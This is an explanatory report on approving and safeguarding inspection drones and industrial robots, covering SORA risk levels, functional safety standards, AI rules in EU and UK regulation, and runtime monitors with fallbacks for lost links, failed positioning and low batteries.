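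The required strength of containment depends on the drone's size, the SAIL, the average population density of the adjacent area and any very large outdoor gatherings nearby. If the village covers one square kilometre of an 80-square-kilometre adjacent area, the average is about 35 people per square kilometre, and low containment is enough. Requirements are stricter for larger aircraft. At the same SAIL, an eight-metre drone would need high containment beside an area averaging 1,000 people per square kilometre.

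JARUS uses the average because it assumes that a runaway drone flies off in a random direction. That assumption is doubtful here because the power line leads to the village, and a drone that failed to detect a lost link could follow the line there.

Low containment still offers some protection. In the 2023 briefing, EASA equated it with an older rule that no probable failure of the drone or an outside system may take the drone beyond the zone where it is allowed to operate. Where mobile coverage is patchy, a lost link is a probable failure, so the company would have to show that the drone lands or turns back when the link drops.

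Approval for the village would not automatically let the drone fly on without a link either. JARUS treats a flight as under control while the crew can manage the situation and nobody is in immediate danger, and as out of control if the drone leaves its planned route and the pilot cannot command it. A drone that keeps to its route without a link fits neither description well, so the company would need to settle this with the authority before relying on such a flight.

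### The evidence at each level

In step 9, the company uses its SAIL to look up how thoroughly it must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives. These cover the organisation, its crew, the drone's design and the services it depends on. JARUS grades each objective by robustness, which combines how well a measure reduces risk with how strong the evidence is that it does. The weaker of the two sets the grade, so an excellent parachute with no test data is graded low.

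At low robustness, the company usually just declares that it meets the objective. At medium robustness, it must provide supporting evidence, such as test results. At high robustness, the authority or another competent body checks the evidence. The table shows how some of the objectives change.

| Objective | SAIL II (farmland) | SAIL III | SAIL IV (village) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent operator | Low | Medium | High |
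| Validated operating procedures | Medium | High | High |
| Suitable control link | Low | Low | Medium |
| Adequate external services | Low | Medium | High |
| Safe and reliable system design | Not required | Low | Medium |
| Design for adverse conditions | Not required | Medium | High |

All 17 objectives become stricter between SAIL II and SAIL IV. Over farmland, the company can declare that the mobile network is adequate, and it does not have to show the authority that the drone's design suits bad weather. Over the village, an independent party must verify both. The network's adequacy may be harder to prove, since a telephone company has little reason to open its systems to inspection for five drones.

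In the EU, moving from SAIL III to SAIL IV also changes who checks the drone's design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI a type certificate, the full design approval that crewed aircraft have. If the manufacturer has not obtained the report, the company cannot fly over the village at SAIL IV, even with a well-trained crew. It would have to buy a different drone or reduce the operation to SAIL III.

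Some guidance exists for these middle levels. EASA has published an accepted way to declare that a system is safe and reliable enough for SAIL III. *ED-341 Guidelines for Showing Compliance with SAIL III and IV*, from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, helps operators with the objectives that do not concern design.

Finally, the company assembles its claims and evidence in a comprehensive safety portfolio (step 10). JARUS describes the portfolio as a structured argument, so it is a safety case in which the regulator has fixed much of the structure. JARUS also advises applicants to show the authority their risk classes and planned evidence after step 9, before they spend money on tests. The common structure makes applications easier to compare, but none of the 17 objectives specifically covers software trained on examples, so the company would still need a method such as AMLAS to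 justify the software that detects people in the landing field.

### Earning approval by flying

A company that buys its drones may never see the design data behind some of these objectives. It can instead rely on the results of functional testing, in which the designer flies the drone for a set number of hours in realistic conditions without a failure. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, sets the minimum at 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II, 3,000 for SAIL III and 30,000 for SAIL IV in its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology*. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also gives 3,000 hours for SAIL III.

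The hours follow the 3/n rule for incident-free records. After 3,000 incident-free hours, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the drone goes out of control less than once per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the target of one death per million hours is met only if no more than one loss of control in 1,000 kills somebody. The ground risk class is meant to ensure this, so an error in the population estimate matters a great deal.

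Flight hours count only if the flights resemble the intended operation, and the flights must include the limits of what the drone can do, such as the strongest wind it is permitted to fly in. Engineers also cause failures on purpose to test safeguards that ordinary flights rarely trigger. If the drone goes out of control, the designer must find the cause, and some or all of the earlier hours may no longer count after a redesign.

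The UK CAA also warns that some systems, including software, can't be analysed accurately from flight hours. It refers designers to other methods, such as model checking, which FDR4 used to check the nuclear robot's wrapper exhaustively. This is a large exception for an autonomous drone, because its software decides whether to land in the field or fly on.

An operator can also use its own record to move up a level. In the UK CAA's example, an operator at SAIL II flies over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may move to SAIL III and fly over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. At seven and a half flight hours a day, the storm company would reach 3,000 hours in about 13 months and 30,000 hours in about 11 years. Operators can pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

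The other operating conditions must stay the same, and the operator has to show that the busier area brings no new hazards. Flying over the village would make both requirements harder to meet, since the airspace above it is in a higher risk class.

### What SORA leaves out

EASA's 2023 briefing listed environmental risk and risk to industrial infrastructure as outside SORA, and the final version 2.5 keeps both exclusions. JARUS counts only deaths among uninvolved people on the ground and in other aircraft. It considers damage to critical infrastructure hard to quantify and thinks countries may judge it differently, so it recommends assessing this risk separately with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure.

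This is a serious gap for an asset owner. If only people involved in the operation can enter a fenced substation, a one-metre drone there gets ground risk class 1, the lowest. Yet a crash into the equipment could cut power to the whole district. Flying close to a power line can likewise lower the air risk class while making the drone more likely to hit a conductor.

A low SAIL therefore does not show that the power line is safe from the drone. The electricity company needs its own distance and wind limits for flights near live equipment, and a plan for the outage that a collision could cause. If a separate firm operates the drone, the electricity company should request an assessment of the risk to the line, because the aviation authority may not require one.

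SORA also leaves out the risk to people who take part in the operation, such as a repair crew that has agreed to work beneath the drone. JARUS has deferred collisions between two drones to a future version and for now expects operators to keep their own aircraft apart. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements from the EU text because it judged them disproportionate. It still recommends checking for vulnerabilities, particularly above SAIL III, but the farmland flight could easily go ahead without a check.

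The benefit of a flight does not enter the calculation either. A flight to find the fault that has left the village without power gets the same SAIL as a flight to film the village for a brochure. This is reasonable because a falling drone is equally dangerous to the villagers in both cases, and most operators probably consider their own flights important. But the method also ignores the harm that grounding a drone can do. An authority that wants to consider that harm must do so outside SORA, perhaps through an emergency permission.

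### Adoption in Europe and the UK

The EU adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025 through Decision 2025/018/R. SORA is an "acceptable means of compliance" in the EU, meaning that authorities recognise it as one way to meet the legal duty to assess risk. The decision applied immediately, but national authorities could continue to accept applications under version 2.0 for a time. EASA recommended that they do so for six months, and expected operators with version 2.0 approvals to be able to keep them for two years.

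EASA received 855 comments on its draft from authorities, manufacturers and operators. Most commenters wanted the EU text to stay close to the JARUS original, so EASA referred their suggested improvements to the work on SORA 3.0.

The UK has used its own version of SORA since April 2025. One difference from EASA's version is that the UK guidance includes a 30,000-hour functional testing route to SAIL IV, while EASA accepts functional testing only up to SAIL III. A manufacturer with 30,000 test hours without a failure could therefore have strong evidence for a UK application and still need a design verification report for the same flight in France.

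### The proposed US rule

The FAA approves some drone flights case by case. In November 2026, it allowed the company Skyways to fly an autonomous drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform at sea, according to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026). The flight was to include a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery. The FAA approved the flight under a 2024 law that lets it approve certain operations by waiver, without writing a new rule or granting an exemption.

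Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace many such approvals with a general rule. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards, and operators would need a permit or, for larger or riskier operations, a certificate. An electricity company would have to build less of the safety argument itself than under SORA, but would also have less freedom to propose its own measures.

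Part 108 shifts responsibility from the pilot to the organisation, and SORA does so only partly. SORA requires the operator to demonstrate its competence from SAIL II upwards, but it keeps a named remote pilot in command of each flight. This difference may shrink as automation advances. EASA already accepts that some highly automated drones may fly with no way for a remote pilot to intervene.

According to AVweb, the final rule was still under review on 3 December 2026 and due on 7 December. It may differ from the proposal. Industry officials see the rule as only a starting point for flights on a commercial scale, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

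### Who gives way

The proposal would also change who has the right of way, and drone operators and pilots of crewed aircraft disagree about this change. Small drones in the United States must currently give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would still give way to aircraft that broadcast their position and to traffic using an airport. In most other places, an aircraft without a transmitter would have to give way to the drone. Right beside power lines and similar structures, the drone would have the right of way over all aircraft.

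The change would spare drone operators the expense of detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position. A small receiver can pick up broadcasts, but detecting aircraft without them takes cameras, radar or microphones, either on the drone or along the route. A long power line could require a lot of this equipment to guard against aircraft that rarely appear.

Pilots' organisations, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, object that crewed aircraft would have to avoid drones their pilots can hardly see. Many gliders, crop sprayers and older light aircraft fly legally without a transmitter. A one-metre drone seen from 500 metres away spans about a tenth of a degree. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers that distance in about eight seconds, so its pilot has that long to notice the drone, recognise it and turn.

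The pilots have the stronger argument on safety, because a duty to give way prevents collisions only if the person who must give way can see the other aircraft. Putting a transmitter in every low-flying aircraft would resolve most of their objection, but aircraft owners would have to pay for a problem that drones created. SORA leaves the burden with the drone operator, since its air risk classes depend on how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft, whether or not they carry transmitters. Giving drones priority beside power lines is easier to defend because few aircraft fly there. However, some of those aircraft are helicopters inspecting the same line, and the electricity company itself may have sent one after a storm.

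## How robots on industrial sites are approved

Usually no single authority approves robots that walk through a gas plant, climb a storage tank or swim along a pipeline. Unlike the storm drones, they do not fly, so they do not need an aviation authority's permission. In the EU, the manufacturer declares that the robot complies with product law, in some cases after an outside body has examined it. The company that runs the site then decides whether the robot may enter, and answers to its safety regulator for that decision. Both the manufacturer and the site operator rely heavily on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong.

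### Safety functions and integrity levels

The main standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers start from a hazard and define a safety function, an action that keeps the equipment in a safe state or returns it to one. For a four-legged inspection robot, one safety function might be "If a person comes within three metres, the robot stops within 1.3 seconds." The function includes everything from the sensor to the legs, so an unreliable motor controller makes the whole function unreliable, even if the sensor is perfect.

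A risk assessment then assigns the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Higher levels allow fewer dangerous failures, those that stop the function from working when needed. For a function needed no more than about once a year, such as a shutdown after a gas alarm, the standard limits the chance of failure each time it is needed. For a function needed more often, the standard limits the failure rate over time.

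| SIL | Rarely needed: fails on | Often needed: one dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 occasions | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Workers cross the robot's path every day, so the last column applies to the function that stops the robot for people. If the assessment requires SIL 2, this function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 years for one robot running continuously.

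Engineers calculate the failure rate of hardware from failure data on its parts. Software does not wear out, but any fault in it is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. IEC 61508 therefore relies on how developers work, and requires stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement into the design, and test the software against it.

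### Why learned software fits badly

The robot may detect people with a camera and software trained on example pictures. The safety consultancy Adelard examines such components in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a person in every possible picture. Adelard observes that if somebody could, conventional software could probably do the job. The training pictures therefore serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designer intended.

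Without detailed requirements, a reviewer has nothing to trace through the design. Models are also hard to repair. A programmer can correct one faulty line of ordinary code, but retraining a model to recognise kneeling workers may change how it responds to every other picture. Testing cannot fully make up for these problems, because a model that handles two similar pictures correctly may still fail on one that lies between them.

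The failures also depend on what the camera sees, which makes a failure rate misleading. Suppose the detector misses a person in one picture out of 10,000. If the misses were independent, two in a row would happen once in 100 million pairs. But a worker crouching behind a pipe looks much the same in consecutive pictures, so a detector that misses the worker once will probably keep missing them. The rate also changes if people crouch behind pipes more often at the plant than in the test pictures.

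Adelard concludes that a learned component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. It does not rule out using one, since the benefits may outweigh the added risk and other parts of the system may catch its errors.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, describes three ways to combine AI with safety functions: AI can carry out part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. TR 5469 sorts AI technologies into those for which existing safety standards are enough, those for which other methods can fill the gaps, and those for which no known methods suffice. It offers advice and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a robot against it.

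A three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to add requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 provides examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

Until such requirements exist, keeping AI out of the safety function is easiest to defend. AI can plan the robot's route while a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whenever anything comes too close. However, a simple scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pipe, so the robot will stop often in a crowded plant and may not finish its round. Scanners designed for wheeled vehicles on flat floors are also poorly suited to a robot that tilts on stairs.

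### A legged robot in a gas plant

In this invented example, a gas company wants a 50-kilogram legged robot to make daily rounds, reading gauges and looking for leaks. Before the robot enters the site, the company must show that the robot cannot ignite gas, stops for people and will not damage the plant, and that staff can recover it if it fails.

A spark of about 0.3 millijoules can ignite methane mixed with air, and so can a hot surface. Under the EU's explosive-atmosphere rules, known as ATEX, the site's operator divides the plant into zones and the manufacturer builds equipment to suit them. In zone 0, explosive gas is present constantly, often or for long periods. In zone 1, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In zone 2, it is unlikely and would last only a short time. Equipment for zone 1 must not ignite gas even with the faults designers normally expect, while equipment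 for zone 2 has to be safe only in normal operation. A robot's certificate covers it as built, so adding a better camera could invalidate the certificate.

An uncertified robot might still make a single visit if staff test the air first and the robot carries a gas detector that switches it off when gas appears. But switching off is a poor minimum risk condition here, because the robot would be standing in the gas with a charged battery and warm motors, and it would stop looking for the leak when the company most needed to find it. For routine rounds, certification therefore matters to continuity as well as to safety.

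The stopping distance has to allow for the movement of both the robot and the person. At one metre per second, a robot that takes half a second to react and another 0.8 seconds to stop travels 0.9 metres. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in the same time. The robot must therefore detect the worker at least three metres away, and must slow down at corners where it cannot see that far. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which software checked the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a worker against limits from robot safety standards. Detection is harder in a real gas plant because of steam, glare and people who appear from behind tanks.

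Cutting the power stops many machines safely, but a legged robot without power may collapse, possibly falling down a staircase onto someone below. The robot therefore has to stop walking, keep its balance and lower itself before its motors switch off. This makes the balance software part of the safety function, so it needs the same quality of evidence as the rest of that function. A simpler solution is to keep the robot off stairs when people are nearby.

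The damage a robot could do to a plant depends mostly on its route. A falling robot could break a thin pipe or knock a valve handle, and its radio might disturb nearby instruments. The plant's engineers should walk the route, mark places where a fall would be serious and test the radio beside sensitive equipment. They cannot leave this to the manufacturer, because it does not know which pipes are important.

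If the robot breaks down, somebody has to go in and fetch it, possibly through gas. It may also be blocking an escape route. The company should practise the recovery with the real robot and count how often staff have to fetch it. If a robot replaces 300 human rounds a year but needs 20 rescues, people still have to go in for those rescues, sometimes in worse conditions than on an ordinary round.

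Climbing and underwater robots need other ways to stop safely. A crawler on the side of a tank must hold on when its power fails, which is a reason to use permanent magnets instead of electromagnets. A safety line can catch it if it slips. A slightly buoyant underwater vehicle will float to the surface if it loses power, unless it is inside a flooded pipe. In an underwater project described by Farrell and colleagues, researchers verified the neural networks that interpret sonar images, as well as parts of the vehicle's control system. But they only partly knew how the surrounding water would behave, so their proofs cannot guarantee a safe mission.

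### What the UK nuclear regulator found hard to assess

UK nuclear law sets goals and largely leaves the methods to the site's operator. The operator must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" and argue in its safety case that it has done so. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked with operators and other regulators on trial safety arguments for AI. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes the results, which do not commit ONR to any future decision.

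In one case, software sorts X-ray-type images of welds into cleared and defective. A qualified person reviews every image that the software marks as having a serious defect but only samples the cleared ones. The developers aim to show with 95% confidence that the software detects 90% of serious defects, which is the current industry standard. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images with 20 serious defects, software that finds 90% of them would leave two among the cleared images. A person who checks 5% of the cleared images would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of those two defects.

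The developers' training and test sets also contain only images with defects, so the tests cannot show how often the software wrongly flags a sound weld. Images of sound welds would be easy to collect, but images of defects are scarce because the welds are usually good. ONR suggests that developers consider artificial images or data from other uses, although they would then have to show that these resemble real defects.

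The other case covers two systems for nuclear waste. One would monitor falling sludge and estimate how runny it is, so that staff can decide how far to fill a container. The other picks out particular items in mixed waste, and a separate gamma detector without AI checks their radioactivity. This second system has a detection rate of about 80%, while the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. The gamma detector is a strong safeguard against items that the software picks out by mistake, but if it checks only the items picked out, it cannot catch those the software misses.

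ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with existing rules, but the project also showed how much evidence is missing. When requirements are incomplete, an assessor has no clear reference for what counts as a failure. There is little operating experience for comparing AI with its alternatives. It is also hard to decide how much testing to repeat after an update or a gradual change in the data.

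Operators may also struggle to get evidence from their suppliers, who may want to protect their models and training data. The operator remains legally accountable, but ONR reports that few people in the nuclear industry have the skills to judge such products. This shortage could matter more for a small inspection company than for a large nuclear site that can hire specialists.

Conventional safety software on UK nuclear sites needs evidence of excellent development, as well as an independent assessment. Adelard expects that both will be hard to provide for learned software, because good practice in AI development is not yet settled and an independent assessor can often do little more than test the finished model.

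ONR argues that goal-based rules suit AI better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up. That is probably right for an operator with a new kind of safeguard. But the missing evidence is still needed under flexible rules, and ONR expects each application to need its own framework for now. Its advice to start with strict controls and relax them as experience grows is sensible, provided the operator designs the site so that it can change those controls later. The gas company could follow this advice by sending a worker with the robot on its first rounds.

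### EU rules and their dates

Most ground, climbing and underwater robots count as machines in EU law. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP. The Regulation addresses autonomous machines and software directly, for example by providing for a remote supervisor who can stop an autonomous mobile machine. It also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this phrase includes models that stop learning before sale, such as the weld software.

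The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved the main AI requirements for machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission must now write them into the Machinery Regulation.

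| Rules | Current date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The gas company's robot could therefore come under two sets of AI rules. Software that stops the robot to avoid hitting people is part of the machine, while software that finds gas leaks may be a safety component of critical infrastructure. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements for machines still apply between January 2027 and August 2028. Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act once the EU has recognised them.

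Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties take effect for them must meet those duties only if their design later changes significantly. An operator that buys early may avoid the duties for years, but it will receive less evidence from its supplier.

### Which inspection systems are safety components

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists six uses in the AI Act's critical-infrastructure category: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not mention mines, and inspecting a bridge for cracks may not count as managing road traffic.

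Even on a listed network, the duties apply only to safety components. The Omnibus defines these as components intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The text published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

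| System | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| Software that detects people and stops the robot | Yes, of the machine |
| Leak detection that automatically shuts off a gas supply | Very probably |
| Route planning that only saves battery power | Probably not |
| Picture sorting for a routine maintenance archive | Probably not |
| Damage detection that helps decide whether to switch a power line back on | Probably, but the text is unclear |

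The last case is difficult because the software does not create the danger when it misses a broken insulator, and a person makes the final decision. A supplier could describe the software as a way to save inspection time. But the electricity company may switch on the line because the software found nothing, and somebody could be hurt. The AI Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, which suggests that a system can qualify without controlling anything.

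The definition also refers to a component "of a product or of an AI system", and a regional power line is not obviously either. A supplier could also use a separate exemption for AI that only prepares material for a human assessment, if the AI poses no significant risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May 2026, two months before legislators changed the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule authoritatively on what the definition means.

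Whether the storm company's software counts as high-risk could depend on how the company uses it. Using it to decide which pole the crew visits first mostly affects efficiency, as long as the power line stays off and the crew checks the other poles. If the company relies on a clean result to switch the line back on, people's safety depends on the software. If the supplier sold it only for planning repairs, this new use could make the company its legal provider, and the company would then have to meet the high-risk duties itself.

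## Monitors and fallbacks during operation

A safety case and an approval set a drone's limits before take-off. During flight, onboard equipment has to detect when the drone is about to break a limit and respond in time. The electricity company cannot leave this to its remote supervisor, because some of the most dangerous moments begin when the supervisor's link to the drone fails.

Some fighter aircraft already carry equipment that can override the pilot to prevent a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 hard over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce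 runtime assurance, in which a small, trusted part of a system overrides a larger part when safety requires it. The larger part may be a person, as in the F-16, or software that is too complex to verify fully.

### A checked fallback behind a complex controller

In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller flies the drone in normal conditions. When a simpler runtime monitor detects that a limit is close, a switch gives control to a thoroughly checked fallback controller. The fallback may do little more than brake and hover, so engineers can analyse it much more completely than the complex controller.

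The standards body ASTM applies this idea to aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which describes the monitor, the switch, the fallback and an input manager that checks incoming data. Under the standard, if the monitor finds that the complex function is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor should disconnect that function and start the recovery. A person may act as the fallback, as safety pilots do on test flights.

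*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, traces the Simplex design to 1998 and explains two of the standard's main demands. The trusted parts must meet the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed by itself, so the same rigour applies to much less software. The developer must also show that wherever the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation there. For example, a storm drone that can fly in stronger gusts than its fallback can handle would have to stay on the ground in those gusts.

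This arrangement makes software updates easier, since the manufacturer can improve the complex controller without verifying the monitor and fallback again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it still requires some confidence in the complex controller. A controller that trips the monitor every few minutes may be safe, but it will inspect little of the line.

Some useful fallback controllers are hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. It proves that, in a model of groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, the architecture prevents collisions even though the controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands.

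### One cycle at the edge of the village

Suppose the company allows its drones to fly only over the farmland and draws a geofence, a boundary the drone must not cross, just outside the first houses. Several times a second, the monitor measures the drone's position and speed and predicts where it would stop if the fallback took over now. If that point is too close to the boundary, the monitor switches control to the fallback, which brakes the drone.

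The prediction is necessary because a drone can be inside the boundary but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They therefore distinguish states that currently break no rule from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep obeying the rule.

For a drone flying straight at the geofence, the distance it needs is:

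v × t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the drone's speed over the ground, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is how strongly it brakes. The delay includes the age of the position reading, the wait for the next check and the response time of the motors. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the drone travels 22.5 metres before it brakes and 37.5 metres while braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop.

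| Situation | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 1.5 s delay, braking at 3 m/s² | 22.5 m | 37.5 m | 60 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 15 m | 16.7 m | 31.7 m |
| Top speed of 23 m/s | 34.5 m | 88.2 m | 122.7 m |
| Delay of 3 s | 45 m | 37.5 m | 82.5 m |
| Braking at 2 m/s² | 22.5 m | 56.3 m | 78.8 m |

Flying a third slower nearly halves the stopping distance, so slowing down near the village may be the company's cheapest safety measure. The drone's estimated position may also be wrong by a few metres, so with a five-metre allowance, the monitor trips when the boundary is 65 metres away. The drone then brakes in SORA's contingency volume, before it reaches the ground risk buffer.

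The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it did so as soon as the drone was 66 metres from the boundary, the complex controller might steer the drone straight back towards the village, and control would switch back and forth. Hawkins and colleagues suggest hysteresis, which here means making the condition for leaving the fallback stricter than the condition for entering it. For example, the company could require the drone to be at least 100 metres away for at least ten seconds.

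A full switch is not always necessary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change a command only as much as safety requires. If a drone approached the geofence at an angle, such a filter would remove only its motion towards the houses, and the drone would continue along the boundary, still taking pictures.

### When satellite positioning fails

A geofence is only as reliable as the drone's estimate of its own position. A complete loss of satellite signals is fairly easy to detect, because the receiver can flag too few signals or too much interference. A wrong but plausible position is harder to detect, because the drone has to compare it with another measurement.

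A satellite receiver that has more signals than it needs can detect a faulty one, because it will not fit with the rest. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this method to an aircraft that works out its position from pictures of a runway. The software locates known points on the runway and calculates how badly they fit together. When the researchers moved some predicted points 184 metres from their true places, the misfit separated these cases from normal ones. This error was large and artificial, and a smaller one, or one that shifted every point consistently, would probably be harder to detect.

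Without satellite positioning, a drone can estimate its position from motion sensors and cameras, or land. The mine drone in the ASUMI project retraces its path, but the storm drone would struggle to do this over a featureless field. If it misjudged the wind by two metres per second, its position estimate would be 120 metres out after a minute, twice its stopping distance at the geofence. Flying home is therefore a poor fallback, and hovering is little better, because a drone without a position reference drifts with the wind. Landing promptly limits the error, but a drone next to the line should first back away, using its camera or laser scanner, to avoid descending into a conductor.

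### When the radio link fails

The drone can detect a lost link by counting the seconds since the last message from the control room. Short gaps are normal where coverage is patchy, so the company has to choose how long the drone should wait before treating the link as lost. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies 30 metres in two seconds and 90 metres in six seconds, the length of gap that FAA flight reports count. A shorter wait keeps the drone further from the village but ends more flights because of gaps that would have closed by themselves.

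A drone that loses its signal can hover, go back to where it last had one, return to base, land or continue. A common return-home procedure is to climb to a set height and fly straight back. This can be dangerous near a power line. If the line bends around a hill, the direct route home may cross the conductors, and a drone inspecting them from below could hit them as it climbs. A greater height clears the cables on the way back but brings the drone closer to any helicopters. Retracing the outbound route avoids obstacles the drone has already passed safely, but it uses more battery power, and a loose conductor may have moved in the meantime.

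A drone that loses its signal can return to where it last had a good one, so that the supervisor can help. But if a storm has just knocked out the mast, the drone will wait there for a signal that does not return, so it needs a time limit and a second fallback that works without the network.

### When something is in the way

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes how PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, avoids obstacles. The autopilot generates the next points on the route without taking obstacles into account. A separate module checks those points using a depth camera and distance sensors, and replaces any that would take the drone too close to an obstacle. The drone in the study has a single forward-facing camera, so it must turn to look for a way round. Sometimes it fails to settle on one of two routes and flies into the narrow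 gap between the obstacles.

The usual fallback when an aircraft approaches is a quick descent. A drone that descends at four metres per second needs ten seconds to drop from 60 metres to 20. In that time, a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 600 metres, so the drone must detect it at least that far away. Descending also brings the drone closer to wires, trees and people on the ground. Where the drone flies above the conductors, the company might have it move sideways before it descends, and require earlier detection to allow for the extra time.

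### When the battery runs low

A fixed battery percentage is a poor trigger for turning back because the energy needed to return depends on the wind. At an airspeed of 15 metres per second, a drone three kilometres from base gets home in 200 seconds on a calm day, but needs about 430 seconds against a headwind of eight metres per second. The monitor should therefore recalculate the energy needed to return throughout the flight and add a reserve.

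Runtime monitors often check only the next few seconds of operation. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget. On the storm drone, such a monitor would refuse a closer look at one insulator if the detour would leave too little power to inspect the rest of the line.

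If the drone can no longer reach its base, it should fly to a landing place the company chose in advance. If it cannot reach that either, it has to land wherever it is, and software can help choose the spot. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025) tested a system that looks for a safer landing zone while the drone descends. The system did better than landing at random positions in four urban settings, which is encouraging, although random landing is an easy standard to beat.

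Ground robots have more time to wait for help. Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled a nuclear patrol robot that aborts its mission when its battery falls below a threshold, although someone may then have to retrieve it.

These losses can also occur together. A drone that hovers while it waits for a signal uses energy it needs to fly home, so the link monitor may send an instruction to wait while the battery monitor sends one to land. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the aircraft standard requires a clear order of priority, so that the switch always receives one unambiguous instruction. Engineers should test these combinations as well as each loss separately.

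### When the pictures look unfamiliar

Software that learned from example pictures can fail without any equipment breaking. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of detecting such failures in a model that finds runways in pictures taken from landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned approach. Another measures features such as brightness and the number of edges, and rejects pictures with values that were rare in the training data. The third checks for patterns inside the model that differ from those behind its correct detections.

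The model was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 artificial images. Each monitor alone caught roughly a fifth of these errors. Together they caught just under half, but about three-quarters of the images they rejected were ones the model had handled correctly. These false rejections made up 31% of all the images.

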